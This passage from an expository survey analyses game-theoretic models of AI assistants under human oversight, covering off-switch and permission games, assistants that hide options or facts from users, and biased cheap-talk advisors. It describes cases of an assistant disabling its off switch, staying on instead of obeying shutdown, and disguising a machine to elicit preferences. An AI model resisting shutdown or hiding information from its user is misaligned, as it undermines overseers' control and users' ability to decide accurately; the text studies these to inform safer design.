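With enough real words to replace this sort of hint, the assistant can ask every time, but one extra word can make it ask less often. The example Garber and colleagues print doesn't quite prove this, because always asking ties for best, but raising one payoff by half fixes the problem. Here is the corrected example, rescaled so that all twelve cases are equally likely. The human sees the row and the assistant sees the column.

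| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Row 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without any talk, the assistant does best to ask every time, and she says yes only in row 4, for an expected payoff of 30/12, or 2.5. With two words, it does best to ask in columns 1 and 2, using the words to tell them apart, and to act without asking in column 3, where this does little harm. The expected payoff is then 39.5/12, or about 3.29. If it asked in all three columns, two of them would have to share a word, and the payoff would be at most 3.25. With three words, it can name every column, so it does best to ask every time and reaches the benchmark of about 3.46.

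So the assistant goes from always asking to asking two times in three, and then back to always asking. If columns 1 and 2 are rarer, and their payoffs larger to compensate, the assistant almost never asks in the middle case. Surprisingly, in one of Garber and colleagues' games, the assistant asks in fewer cases when the human can no longer send her one-bit message.

These results prove that such games exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. In the two-word example, the gain over always asking is only about 1 percent, so a designer who wanted an assistant that always asks would lose very little.

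### A human who takes the question at face value

So far we have assumed that the human knows the assistant's policy and draws the right conclusion from being asked. Real people may not reason that far. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which players who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead. They also prove that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so finding the best pair in a large game may be hard even with a powerful computer.

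They therefore also study a human who ignores what the question implies and decides only from her own observation. This makes no difference in the three-version game, the bug-fixing game or the file deletion game, because she would have given the same answers anyway. So an assistant can have good reason to act without asking even when she learns nothing from its questions.

But better information can now make things worse. In this example the human sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all six cases are equally likely.

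| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Row 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the exact row, she approves only in row 1, because row 2 averages −0.5, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether it is row 3, she approves in both of the other rows, which together average +0.25. The assistant then asks in column A and switches itself off in column B, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2. Because the payoff is higher when she knows less, an assistant that shared her goals would have a reason to hide information from her.

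*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that a human who infers nothing from being asked can also do serious harm when asking reduces the payoff. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect a failing shelf bracket, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. She puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30 percent, so the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. Since she would say yes even if asked, the robot doesn't ask, and it makes the grab even when it knows the stack will probably topple.

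If she understood that the robot asks only about failing brackets, she would stop it. The robot doesn't know how much she minds an accident, so it thinks she is equally likely to want the grab anyway. Even so, if they agree on what a question means, asking is worth an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 more than never asking.

Repeating the game can solve the problem, but only after accidents or a delay. With a failing bracket, nine grabs in ten drop something, and with a sound one none do, so the operator soon learns from the accidents. The robot could also accept the penalty for asking a question that she ignores this time but takes into account in the next round. Tong proves that asking in every such round beats never asking if the robot is confident enough that she minds accidents. Agreeing in advance on what a question means would avoid both the accidents and the delay.

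### Costly questions, repeated rounds and other aims

Garber and colleagues assume that asking for her approval has no downside. If each question in the file deletion game instead reduces the payoff by c, and the assistant says which code it has when it asks, then asking every time is worth 2 − c. Running legacy code unasked halves the number of questions and is worth 1.75 − c/2. When c exceeds 0.5, the assistant should therefore run legacy code unasked, even though it could explain everything perfectly. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) describe a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) likewise treats human oversight as limited and studies when to use it.

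The single round is another simplification. Freedman and Gleave imagine 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to switch off. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on, do nothing that round and then propose the other action. They fix this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", she must think that no other action is worth trying either.

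An assistant has less reason to keep the switch if it can learn her wishes another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a further condition on their result, so deference depends on both how well the assistant judges its own uncertainty and what other sources of information it has.

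The hardest assumption to secure is that the human and the AI share the same payoffs. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the off-switch result depends on an AI that is already trying to serve the human's interests, and building one is a difficult open problem. Carey made a related objection in a reply to the original game. He wanted systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, checked component works, even if the designers got the rest of the reward wrong. *New paper*, an announcement from the AI safety institute MIRI, summarises his reply. In the file deletion game, an assistant that gained from running code would also skip the question about legacy code. The human couldn't tell from that behaviour whether it was serving her or itself, and handing decisions to a biased assistant raises further problems.

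### Whether the assistant should always ask

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an assistant that always waits for approval. Its five goals, in order of priority, are to wait for the human, keep the off switch working, say only true things, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. The assistant therefore waits in every one-round game of this kind, whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes. This includes all the games in which Garber and colleagues' assistant does best to act without asking.

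In the file deletion game, the payoff is 0.75 lower when the assistant always waits in silence than under the best pair of policies. But Nayebi's assistant can send messages, and if it says which code it has, the payoff is 2. The truthfulness goal doesn't require it to say so, because staying silent isn't lying. Its reason to speak comes from its lowest-ranked goal, doing the task well. Always asking barely reduces the payoff when the assistant can easily tell the human everything relevant. The reduction is large when the assistant can't explain what it knows or when her attention is scarce.

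Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since she may approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that an assistant can satisfy the conditions for deference and still have a negative expected payoff, and that a beneficial assistant can violate them. His guarantee of an expected payoff of at least zero assumes that she switches the assistant off whenever her information favours doing so, and that doing nothing is harmless on average.

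The best argument for asking anyway is that the payoff table may be wrong. Garber and colleagues themselves point out that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. In the file deletion game, the whole advantage of acting unasked comes from the +3 for legacy code on version 1.0. Suppose the assistant is wrong about that number with probability r, and running the code there actually costs her L. If it can't explain itself, acting unasked beats always asking only when

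r < 3/(3 + L)

If L is 3, the assistant can be wrong almost half the time and still do better by going ahead. If L is 97, an error rate above 3 percent is too high for that. An assistant that is right 19 times in 20 could reasonably clear out temporary files without asking, but it should ask before deleting the only copy of her thesis.

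## An assistant that shares the human's goals but hides options

An assistant can also influence a decision by changing what the human sees before she chooses. It might drop results from a search or show her a summary instead of a document. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why even an assistant that shares her goals might keep useful information from her. It may have no other way to pass on what it knows, it may need to find out what she wants, or she may choose better with less information.

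### When hiding counts as interference

The model is a *partially observable assistance game*, in which the human and the assistant each have their own observations and the assistant's actions can affect what the human observes. An *optimal policy pair* is a pair of strategies, one for each side, with the highest possible expected reward.

An action by the assistant is *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. Cutting the power to a camera to stop a fire doesn't count, because leaving the camera on would have had different effects.

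### Ten software versions

Suppose the human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics chips. Only some versions are available, and some of those won't work with her other software. She sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. There is always at least one version that is both available and compatible. The assistant can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from her list before she picks one. The reward is 1 if the version she picks installs and works, and 0 otherwise.

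If the assistant removes nothing from the list, she has to guess. When all the combinations that include at least one working version are equally likely, she picks a working version about 53 percent of the time. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, she always picks one that works. Removing nothing is the only one of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions that avoids interference, and if it always did that, she would still pick a working version only about 53 percent of the time.

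She does worse with the full list than with the shortened one, but this doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, because the full list doesn't contain all the information she gets from the shortened one. What she learns from a shortened list depends on how the assistant shortened it. Suppose versions 3, 5 and 8 are available and only 5 is compatible. If the assistant deleted 3 and 8 at random, she would know less. If it deletes exactly the incompatible versions, she no longer learns that 3 and 8 are available, but she does learn that 5 works, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Neither list can be produced from the other by adding noise.

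Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects would give a more informative signal to a human who knows which policy the assistant follows. Removing the incompatible versions interferes at the level of the action but informs her at the level of the policy. They prove that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair with no interference at the policy level. If a policy interferes, the assistant can switch to a more informative one with the same effects, and they lose nothing because the human can ignore the extra information and act as before.

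Under the policy-level definition, the assistant can also interfere by failing to act. If it knows that a door is locked and doesn't visibly try the handle, it is interfering, because trying the handle would have changed only what the human knows.

She can benefit without understanding any of this, because any version she installs from the shortened list will be a right choice. But if she takes the list at face value, she will wrongly believe that versions 3 and 8 are unavailable. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. A human who takes the list at face value lacks that protection. Her mistake is harmless here, but it would matter if she told a colleague that version 8 had been withdrawn.

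Two of their theorems describe when the assistant doesn't need to hide options. The first covers an assistant that observes nothing the human doesn't. In that case, at least one optimal pair of policies includes no interfering actions, and in one of their examples such an assistant even turns a disabled error log back on. The theorem needs no assumption about communication, since the assistant has no private knowledge to share, but it does assume that the human follows her policy in that optimal pair.

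The second theorem covers an assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed, without hiding anything from her. The messages must take no time or effort, be able to carry everything the assistant knows, and be perfectly clear to her. Real conversations may not meet these conditions, but in the software example the message is only ten yes-or-no answers, so silently removing versions has little advantage over telling her. Removal is easier to justify when a search engine has to rule out a million pages.

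### A staged choice

An assistant may also distort what the human sees to learn her values. Suppose she is choosing between two machines in a computing cluster. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary ones (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPU is made by Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both machines are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. Later the assistant will have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

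The assistant can make one of today's machines look like a GPU machine and see which machine the human picks. The right make is worth 1 today, and the right type of machine is worth 10 later. If she is equally likely to prefer either make and either type, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the assistant does | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
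| Disguises one as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the real machines and asks her, at no cost | 1 | 10 | 11 |

With the disguise, she gets the make she prefers only half the time, but her choice reveals which type of machine she wants. She could reveal this without the disguise if she and the assistant had agreed that picking the first machine means "I like GPUs". That also gives 10.5, but it requires a prearranged code and a human willing to ignore which machine she prefers, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games, every optimal policy pair needs either a human who sends such signals or an assistant that interferes at both levels. This stays true even if the assistant has no private information or can send her any message it likes, because the assistant still lacks information that only she has.

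The problem disappears if the human and the assistant can send each other messages. There is then an optimal policy pair in which she takes what she sees at face value and picks whatever is best for her now, and the assistant never interferes at either level. As before, the theorem assumes that messages are free and perfectly clear.

Emmons and colleagues defend the staged choice by arguing that an assistant with many decisions to make can't keep asking. But in the table, asking is better than the disguise as long as the question lowers her payoff by less than 0.5, a twentieth of what is at stake in the later job. The assistant could also use one answer for every later job of the same kind. A loyal assistant would therefore rarely need to invent a machine to find out something it could ask her directly.

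### The summary and the manual

An assistant may also have a reason to hide information from a human who makes mistakes, even if neither of them knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

exp(β × the action's expected payoff)

At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she chooses the best action almost every time. She makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value.

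She has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth 7 or 1, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. After reading the summary she expects the better setting to be worth 4. At β = 1 the expected payoffs are

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

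manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

A human who never erred would get 4 with either the summary or the manual. With the summary, the human in this example picks the wrong setting 1.8 percent of the time. With the manual, she almost never errs when 7 is at stake, but errs 27 percent of the time when only 1 is at stake. Her frequent small losses with the manual add up to more than her rare larger losses with the summary.

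The advantage disappears for a human who makes more mistakes. At β = 0.5, the manual gives 3.71 and the summary 3.52. They are equal when β is about 0.77. When her choices are close to random, knowing that 7 is at stake helps her concentrate, and this gains her more than she loses from the extra errors when only 1 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that extra information never hurts if β is low enough. When β is high enough, she does better without information that only tells her how much better the best option is.

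The example comes with the explanation that a long manual is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. The human reads the manual perfectly and then chooses carelessly because little depends on the choice. The example therefore doesn't show that busy people need shorter documents.

In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model the effort of reading directly. A teacher decides what to show a student, who then decides how much of it to take in. The teacher wants the student to answer well and gives no weight to the student's effort. If the state has only two possible values, showing everything is always best. With three or more, the student may pay attention to the wrong distinctions, and the teacher can do better by removing some of them. In their example, the answer to each exam question is "true", "false" or "uncertain". When paying attention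 takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some true or false answers as uncertain. When it takes more effort, she should make some uncertain answers look more definite than they are.

But the student in this model can ignore any material he likes, so having more of it can't make him worse off by his own measure, which counts his effort. Withholding material improves his answers only by making him work in a way he wouldn't have chosen, so the teacher is more like a paternalistic doctor than a loyal assistant. An assistant that weighed the human's effort as the human does would have no reason to withhold anything.

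### How much to hide

Hiding an option lets the assistant act on what it knows about that option, but prevents the human from using what she knows. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the other attribute of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest with Boltzmann errors, considering only the attribute she sees. The assistant's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest values on the attribute it sees, counting any missing value as 0.5.

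They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. They first varied β from 0.01 to 100, with the assistant seeing its attribute for two products. At 0.01 her choice is almost random, so the assistant does best to hide four products and in effect choose for her. As β rises, she makes better use of what she sees, so more is lost by hiding products. They then varied how many products the assistant could see. When it saw none, each additional product it hid lowered the payoff, but when it saw more, hiding more products raised the payoff.

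For a human who always picks the best of what she sees, the expected payoffs can be worked out exactly.

| Products hidden | Assistant sees its attribute for none | for two | for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The pooled-information benchmark is 1.48, so an assistant that knows its attribute for every product can close a little over half of the gap by hiding two or three products. It would have to tell her five numbers to close the whole gap. If the assistant knows its attribute for only two products, hiding helps very little, and hiding three or more makes the outcome worse.

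### Choosing which facts to show

An assistant can also leave every option visible but hide facts about them. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has access to every feature of a case, such as a job application, and shows a busy human only a few. It shares her goals and can't alter the features it shows. A *sophisticated* reader considers why the algorithm chose those features. A *naive* reader takes them at face value and fills in the rest with her best guess.

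Their smallest example can be told as the sale of a used car. The car has faulty brakes, a faulty gearbox or no fault, all equally likely. The assistant can report on one part or stay silent. The buyer then estimates the probability of each fault, and her loss is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose the car is sound. If the assistant tells a naive buyer that the brakes are fine, her estimate for a gearbox fault rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and her loss is 1/4. If it stays silent, both estimates remain at 1/3 and her loss is 2/9. So the assistant does best to name a fault if there is one and otherwise stay silent, which gives her an average loss of 2/27, or about 0.074. A sophisticated buyer would infer from the silence that the car is sound and have no loss.

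Suppose the naive buyer has already tested the brakes herself. When the car is sound, her test raises her gearbox estimate to 1/2, and her average loss rises to 1/12, or about 0.083. Her information is true, but it makes her estimates worse because she ignores what the silence means. Guo and Spiess prove that this can't happen to a sophisticated reader, whose expected squared error never rises when she knows more. A designer who doesn't know what a sophisticated reader already knows can guard against the worst case by assuming that she knows nothing.

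A rule designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones. Suppose a home either has a garage (1) or doesn't (0), and needs repairs costing either 0 or 9 thousand dollars, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one of the two facts. If it shows the garage when the two numbers add up to an odd number and the repair cost otherwise, a sophisticated buyer can work out both facts from either one. A naive buyer who sees only the garage guesses that repairs will cost 4.5 thousand. Across all four combinations, her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm always showed the repair cost. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, even if the algorithm can show only one feature. For naive readers, the problem is manageable if the number of features shown is small and fixed. Guo and Spiess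 recommend designing for naive readers.

Some evidence suggests that such readers are common. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* found that a substantial fraction of people in its experiments considered only the information in front of them, even though somebody had selected it.

Guo and Spiess tested their rules on survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, with 43 features besides the price. They simulated a naive reader who estimates the price and the features she hasn't seen, and scaled her loss to equal 1 when she sees no features. Showing the same ten features for every home reduced the loss to 0.39, and choosing ten separately for each home reduced it to 0.16. Showing all 43 reduced it to 0.24, which was worse than showing the ten chosen for each home.

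That comparison makes hiding look better than it is. The algorithm in this exercise knows each home's price, isn't allowed to state it, and picks features that move the reader's estimate towards it. As with the software list, the selection conveys private knowledge, in this case about the price. This is partly why showing the ten features worked better than showing all 43. An algorithm that had to guess the price itself would gain less.

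### How people respond to what is missing

Experiments suggest that people respond to missing advice in ways these models don't capture. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. On the conditions that the AI system tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time on their own and 50 percent when they saw its predictions. Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Their accuracy was between those two rates, but they left patients untreated more often than clinicians working without AI. They had all ticked a box confirming that the system might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition. One possible explanation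 is that some of them still took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

In *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), an algorithm decided when to show advice to some of the 545 participants, while the others asked for it when they wanted it. People identified noisy images correctly 80 percent of the time when the algorithm decided and 77 percent when they decided themselves. For spotting fraudulent emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent, not a significant difference. People followed 96 percent of the email advice they had requested but only 85 percent of the email advice they hadn't. If they had always followed the unrequested advice, they would have been right about 85 percent of the emails. The algorithm was fairly good at judging when advice would help, but people trusted its advice less when they hadn't asked for it.

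### Telling a loyal filter from a manipulative one

The most serious objection to loyal filtering is that the human can't recognise it. A loyal assistant and one with a sponsor could both show her a list containing only one software version. Suppose the sponsor's version works half the time, and she initially thinks the two kinds of assistant are equally likely. If the version installs and works, she should now be only 67 percent sure that the assistant is loyal. If the sponsor's version always works but costs money, she may never discover that the assistant hid a free one.

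How much this matters depends on what a disloyal assistant would do. With the full list, she is right 53 percent of the time. If a disloyal assistant would show her only versions that fail, she should prefer the filtered list only when she is more than 53 percent sure that the assistant is loyal. If it would show her a sponsor's version that works half the time, she needs to be only 6 percent sure. Guo and Spiess point out that showing only genuine features limits the harm, because a designer with other aims can omit features but can't misstate them.

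Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are hiding something and let them override it. The assistant can easily do this for the software list by showing the compatible versions above a line that reads "7 incompatible versions hidden", with a button that brings the others back so she can check them. If one of the seven would have worked, testing one at random gives her a one in seven chance of catching the assistant's mistake or deception. The assistant can also link to the manual below its summary. At β = 1, she loses about 0.07 on average by opening the manual, which is a small loss in exchange for being able to look.

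This remedy would make the staged choice useless. If she can see from a label that the GPU machine isn't real, she has no reason to pick it, and the assistant learns nothing about her preference, so it would have to ask her instead. A user who wanted a simple rule could reasonably forbid any display that stops working once she knows about it.

A label may not protect her from a filter she doesn't think to question. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown alside user reviews, found that people said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as people ranked the summaries as the stronger influence. These people were already sceptical, so a warning would have added little. A button that restores the missing options is more useful, but only if she presses it.

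## Cheap talk between a biased assistant and a human with private values

Suppose the assistant wants the human to take a little more of something than is good for her. She knows exactly how much more, and the assistant knows that she knows. She can't check what it tells her, but she makes the final choice. Economists call its messages *cheap talk* because the assistant gives up nothing by sending them and they aren't binding. The assistant can still give her some useful information, though usually much less than both of them would like.

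### Why an honest report breaks down

A patient's right dose of a drug is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 milligrams. The assistant knows the right dose and would like her to take 5 milligrams more than that. In units of 100 milligrams, the state s is uniform between 0 and 1, and the bias b is 1/20. If she takes dose a, her loss is (a − s)² and the assistant's is (a − s − b)². This is the standard example of the model that Crawford and Sobel (1982) introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

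Suppose the human believes whatever dose the assistant reports. When the right dose is 20, the assistant says 25. If she notices and subtracts 5 from every report, it says 30. No correction helps, because when the right dose is 20, the assistant will send whichever message makes her take 25. So in equilibrium it can't reveal the exact dose.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the assistant can only say "low", after which she takes 20 milligrams, or "high", after which she takes 70. If the right dose is 30, the assistant wants her to take 35. Since 20 is closer to 35 than 70 is, it truthfully says "low". Exaggerating would raise her dose by 50 milligrams, which is more than it wants. It switches to "high" when the right dose passes 40, because it then wants her to take more than 45, the midpoint between 20 and 70. Her doses are also right given what the messages mean, since 20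 is the middle of the range from 0 to 40 and 70 is the middle of the range from 40 to 100.

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. If two messages lead to actions a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the smaller, the assistant prefers a₂ exactly when s + b is above their midpoint. The states in which it sends a given message therefore form an interval, and her best response is the middle of that interval. Now take a boundary t between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The lower action is ℓ/2 below t and the higher one is ℓ′/2 above it. The assistant's favourite action at t is t + b, and at the boundary it must be indifferent, so

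ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, or ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ₁, their lengths add up to 1 when

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval needs a positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. For b = 1/20, N(N − 1) must be less than 10, which allows three intervals but not four. The three intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467.

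| Right dose (mg) | Message | She takes (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | "low" | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | "medium" | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | "high" | 73.3 |

The assistant's reports become less precise as they get higher, because it always has an incentive to report a higher value. An interval of length ℓ occurs with probability ℓ and leaves her with an average squared error of ℓ²/12. Her expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals, or 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 if she hears nothing. Her root-mean-square error falls from 29 to 13 milligrams.

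Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) work out the solution for several other biases in *Truthful AI Advisors*, an experiment with language models. The figures below also include the example above and the limiting case.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
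| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

Once the bias reaches 1/4, the assistant conveys nothing. If she hears nothing useful, she takes 50 milligrams. An assistant that wants her to take 30 milligrams more than the right dose would rather she took 50 than 0 even when the right dose is 0, so it would never report that the right dose is low.

### Both sides lose

The assistant also loses from her distrust. In any of these equilibria her dose is right on average, so the assistant's expected loss is hers plus b². With b = 1/20, the assistant loses 0.0184 and she loses 0.0159. If the assistant could commit to telling the truth, it would lose only 0.0025 and she would lose nothing. Without that commitment, she would still do better by letting the assistant choose the dose, because its bias would then lose her only 0.0025.

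There is always an equilibrium in which the assistant *babbles*, meaning that its messages have nothing to do with the state and she ignores them. With b = 1/20 there is also an equilibrium with two messages, where her expected loss is 0.0233. Since the assistant's expected loss differs from hers only by b², both agree that three messages are better than two and two better than none. Crawford and Sobel proved under fairly general conditions that, before the assistant learns the state, both prefer the finest set of intervals. (Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of their proofs in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem was right.) The theory does not guarantee that a new user and a new assistant will reach the finest equilibrium.

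Outside this example, it can be hard even to tell whether any equilibrium is better for the listener than babbling. In *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem is NP-hard for games with finitely many states and actions and arbitrary payoffs. If the speaker can commit to a reporting rule, however, finding the speaker's best rule is a routine calculation.

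### When the human speaks first

The patient in these examples had nothing to tell the assistant. Most users have something to tell it, and it seems natural that an assistant would give better advice to users who explain what they want.

If her private knowledge adds to the assistant's, explaining it to the assistant makes no difference. Suppose her ideal dose is s + θ, where the assistant knows s and θ is an adjustment for how well she tolerates side effects. She will add θ to whatever she concludes about s. The assistant's message affects only her estimate of s, so the assistant has the same incentive to mislead her whatever θ is.

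In *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, Chiba and Hori (2020) study the case in which the human's values determine how much the facts matter. Their example can be told as a decision about home insulation. The assistant knows how much heat the house loses, s, and the human knows how much she minds the cold, θ. Both are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent. Her ideal spending is θs, in units of 12,000 dollars. An installer sponsors the assistant, and the assistant wants her to spend 1,000 dollars more than her ideal, so its bias is b = 1/12. She sends it a message, it replies, and she decides how much to spend.

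After the reply she has some estimate e of the heat loss and spends θe. For a given θ, the assistant's loss is

(θs + b − θe)² = θ²(e − s)² − 2bθ(e − s) + b²

It doesn't know θ, so it averages over whatever her message leaves possible. The average is smallest at

e = s + B, where B = b × E[θ] / E[θ²]

The assistant therefore behaves exactly like one in the dose example with a bias of B, which Chiba and Hori call the *induced bias*. If her weight were known to be 1/2, the assistant would have to inflate her estimate of the heat loss by 2b to raise her spending by b. With a lower weight, it would have to exaggerate more to get the same increase.

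If she says nothing, E[θ] is 1/2 and E[θ²] is 1/3, so B = 1/8. By the boundary rule, the assistant can use two intervals, with a cut at 1/2 − 2B = 1/4, so it tells her only whether the heat loss is above or below 1/4. Her expected loss is 0.0122, compared with 0.0278 if it told her nothing.

She can't credibly tell the assistant whether she minds the cold "a lot" (θ above 1/2) or "a little" (θ below 1/2). If the assistant believed her, then after "a lot" B would fall to 0.107 and the cut would move to 0.29, which makes the report slightly more useful. After "a little", B would rise to 0.25 and the assistant would tell her nothing. Everyone would then say "a lot", including people who hardly notice the cold, so the assistant would stop believing it.

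All users want the most precise report they can get from the assistant, so if one message brought a better report than another, nobody would send the other. A user can therefore convey something about her values only with messages that all lead to equally good reports, and Chiba and Hori show that such messages exist. She can say "middling" if θ is between 3/7 and 6/7 and "extreme" if it is below 3/7 or above 6/7. The ratio E[θ]/E[θ²] is 1.5 in both cases, so B is 1/8 whichever she says. The assistant learns almost one bit about her values, but it then tells her whether the heat loss is above or below 1/4, as it would have if she had said nothing.

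This result does not depend on the particular numbers. If every message leaves the same ratio r, then E[θ] = r × E[θ²] after each one. Averaging over the messages gives the same equation for the whole population, so r is the ratio the assistant would have used if the human had said nothing. Chiba and Hori prove that in every equilibrium that is best for the human, the assistant uses the same intervals whatever she tells it.

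Sometimes she should keep quiet about her values. Suppose s is a forecast of inflation, and a high forecast makes some investors want more of a fund and others less, with θ uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A broker's assistant wants every client to hold slightly more of the fund than is best for them. Since E[θ] is zero, B is also zero. The assistant can't tell whether exaggerating inflation would make her buy or sell, so it may as well report the forecast exactly. If she reveals which kind of investor she is, B becomes 1.5b or −1.5b, and the assistant's reports become vague.

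Telling an assistant about one's values can still be useful for reasons unrelated to honesty. A patient who tells her doctor what she cares about saves him from describing forty side effects that don't matter to her. Chiba and Hori's model leaves out this benefit because its assistant has a single fact to report and unlimited room to report it. Their proof also requires quadratic losses and independent information, and they leave open what happens without those assumptions. Where the assumptions hold, though, the result removes one reason to confide in a biased assistant, because explaining one's values won't make it more truthful.

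Knowing her own values helps her even if she never mentions them. If she didn't know how much she would mind the cold, she would act on the average weight, and the induced bias would be b/E[θ] = 2b instead of 1.5b. The assistant would then place the cut at 1/6, and she would learn less. When she knows her weight, the assistant can't predict how strongly she will react to an exaggeration, and it is averse to that risk. So she may benefit from working out what she wants before she consults an assistant with a sponsor.

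### When the human knows some of the facts

Things change if her private knowledge is about the state itself, for example from a second opinion or a home test. *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* (Chen, 2009) shows that, at least under some mild conditions, a human who speaks first can't credibly report such knowledge to an assistant with an upward bias.

The dose example shows why. Suppose the patient's home test comes back "high" with probability s, so someone whose right dose is 70 milligrams gets a "high" result 70 percent of the time. After a "low" result she expects the right dose to be 33 milligrams, and after a "high" result 67. The assistant wants her to take 20 milligrams more than the right dose, so if the right dose is 0, it wants her to take 20.

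If the patient has told the assistant that her test was low, staying vague leads her to take 33 milligrams, which is only 13 more than the assistant wants. Admitting the truth would lead her to take nothing, which is 20 less than it wants, so it stays vague. If she has told it that her test was high, staying vague would lead her to take 67 milligrams. The assistant would rather admit that the dose is low, so it tells her whether the right dose is above or below 22 milligrams. Only patients who say "high" get any advice, so everyone says "high".

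Chen finds an example in which the human gains by revealing part of what she knows, but it requires restrictive conditions. Chen also finds that if the human keeps her signal private, the assistant may tell her whether the state is extreme or moderate without telling her whether it is high or low.

The human's own signal can do harm even when she keeps it private. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2024) asks whether a human who consults a biased expert should want a source of her own. The source makes vague messages riskier for the expert, because he no longer knows how she will react to them, and this *risk effect* encourages him to be precise. But the source also moves her action towards the truth, so exaggerating becomes safer for him because it is less likely to make her overshoot. Moreno de Barreda proves that this *information effect* outweighs the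 risk effect when the signal's errors are symmetric.

In her example, the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and the expert wants an action 1/3 higher than the human's ideal. If the human has no other source of information, she learns only whether the state is 0. The expert reports 0 truthfully because a lie would lead her to choose 3/4, which is further than 0 from the 1/3 he wants. The human's expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

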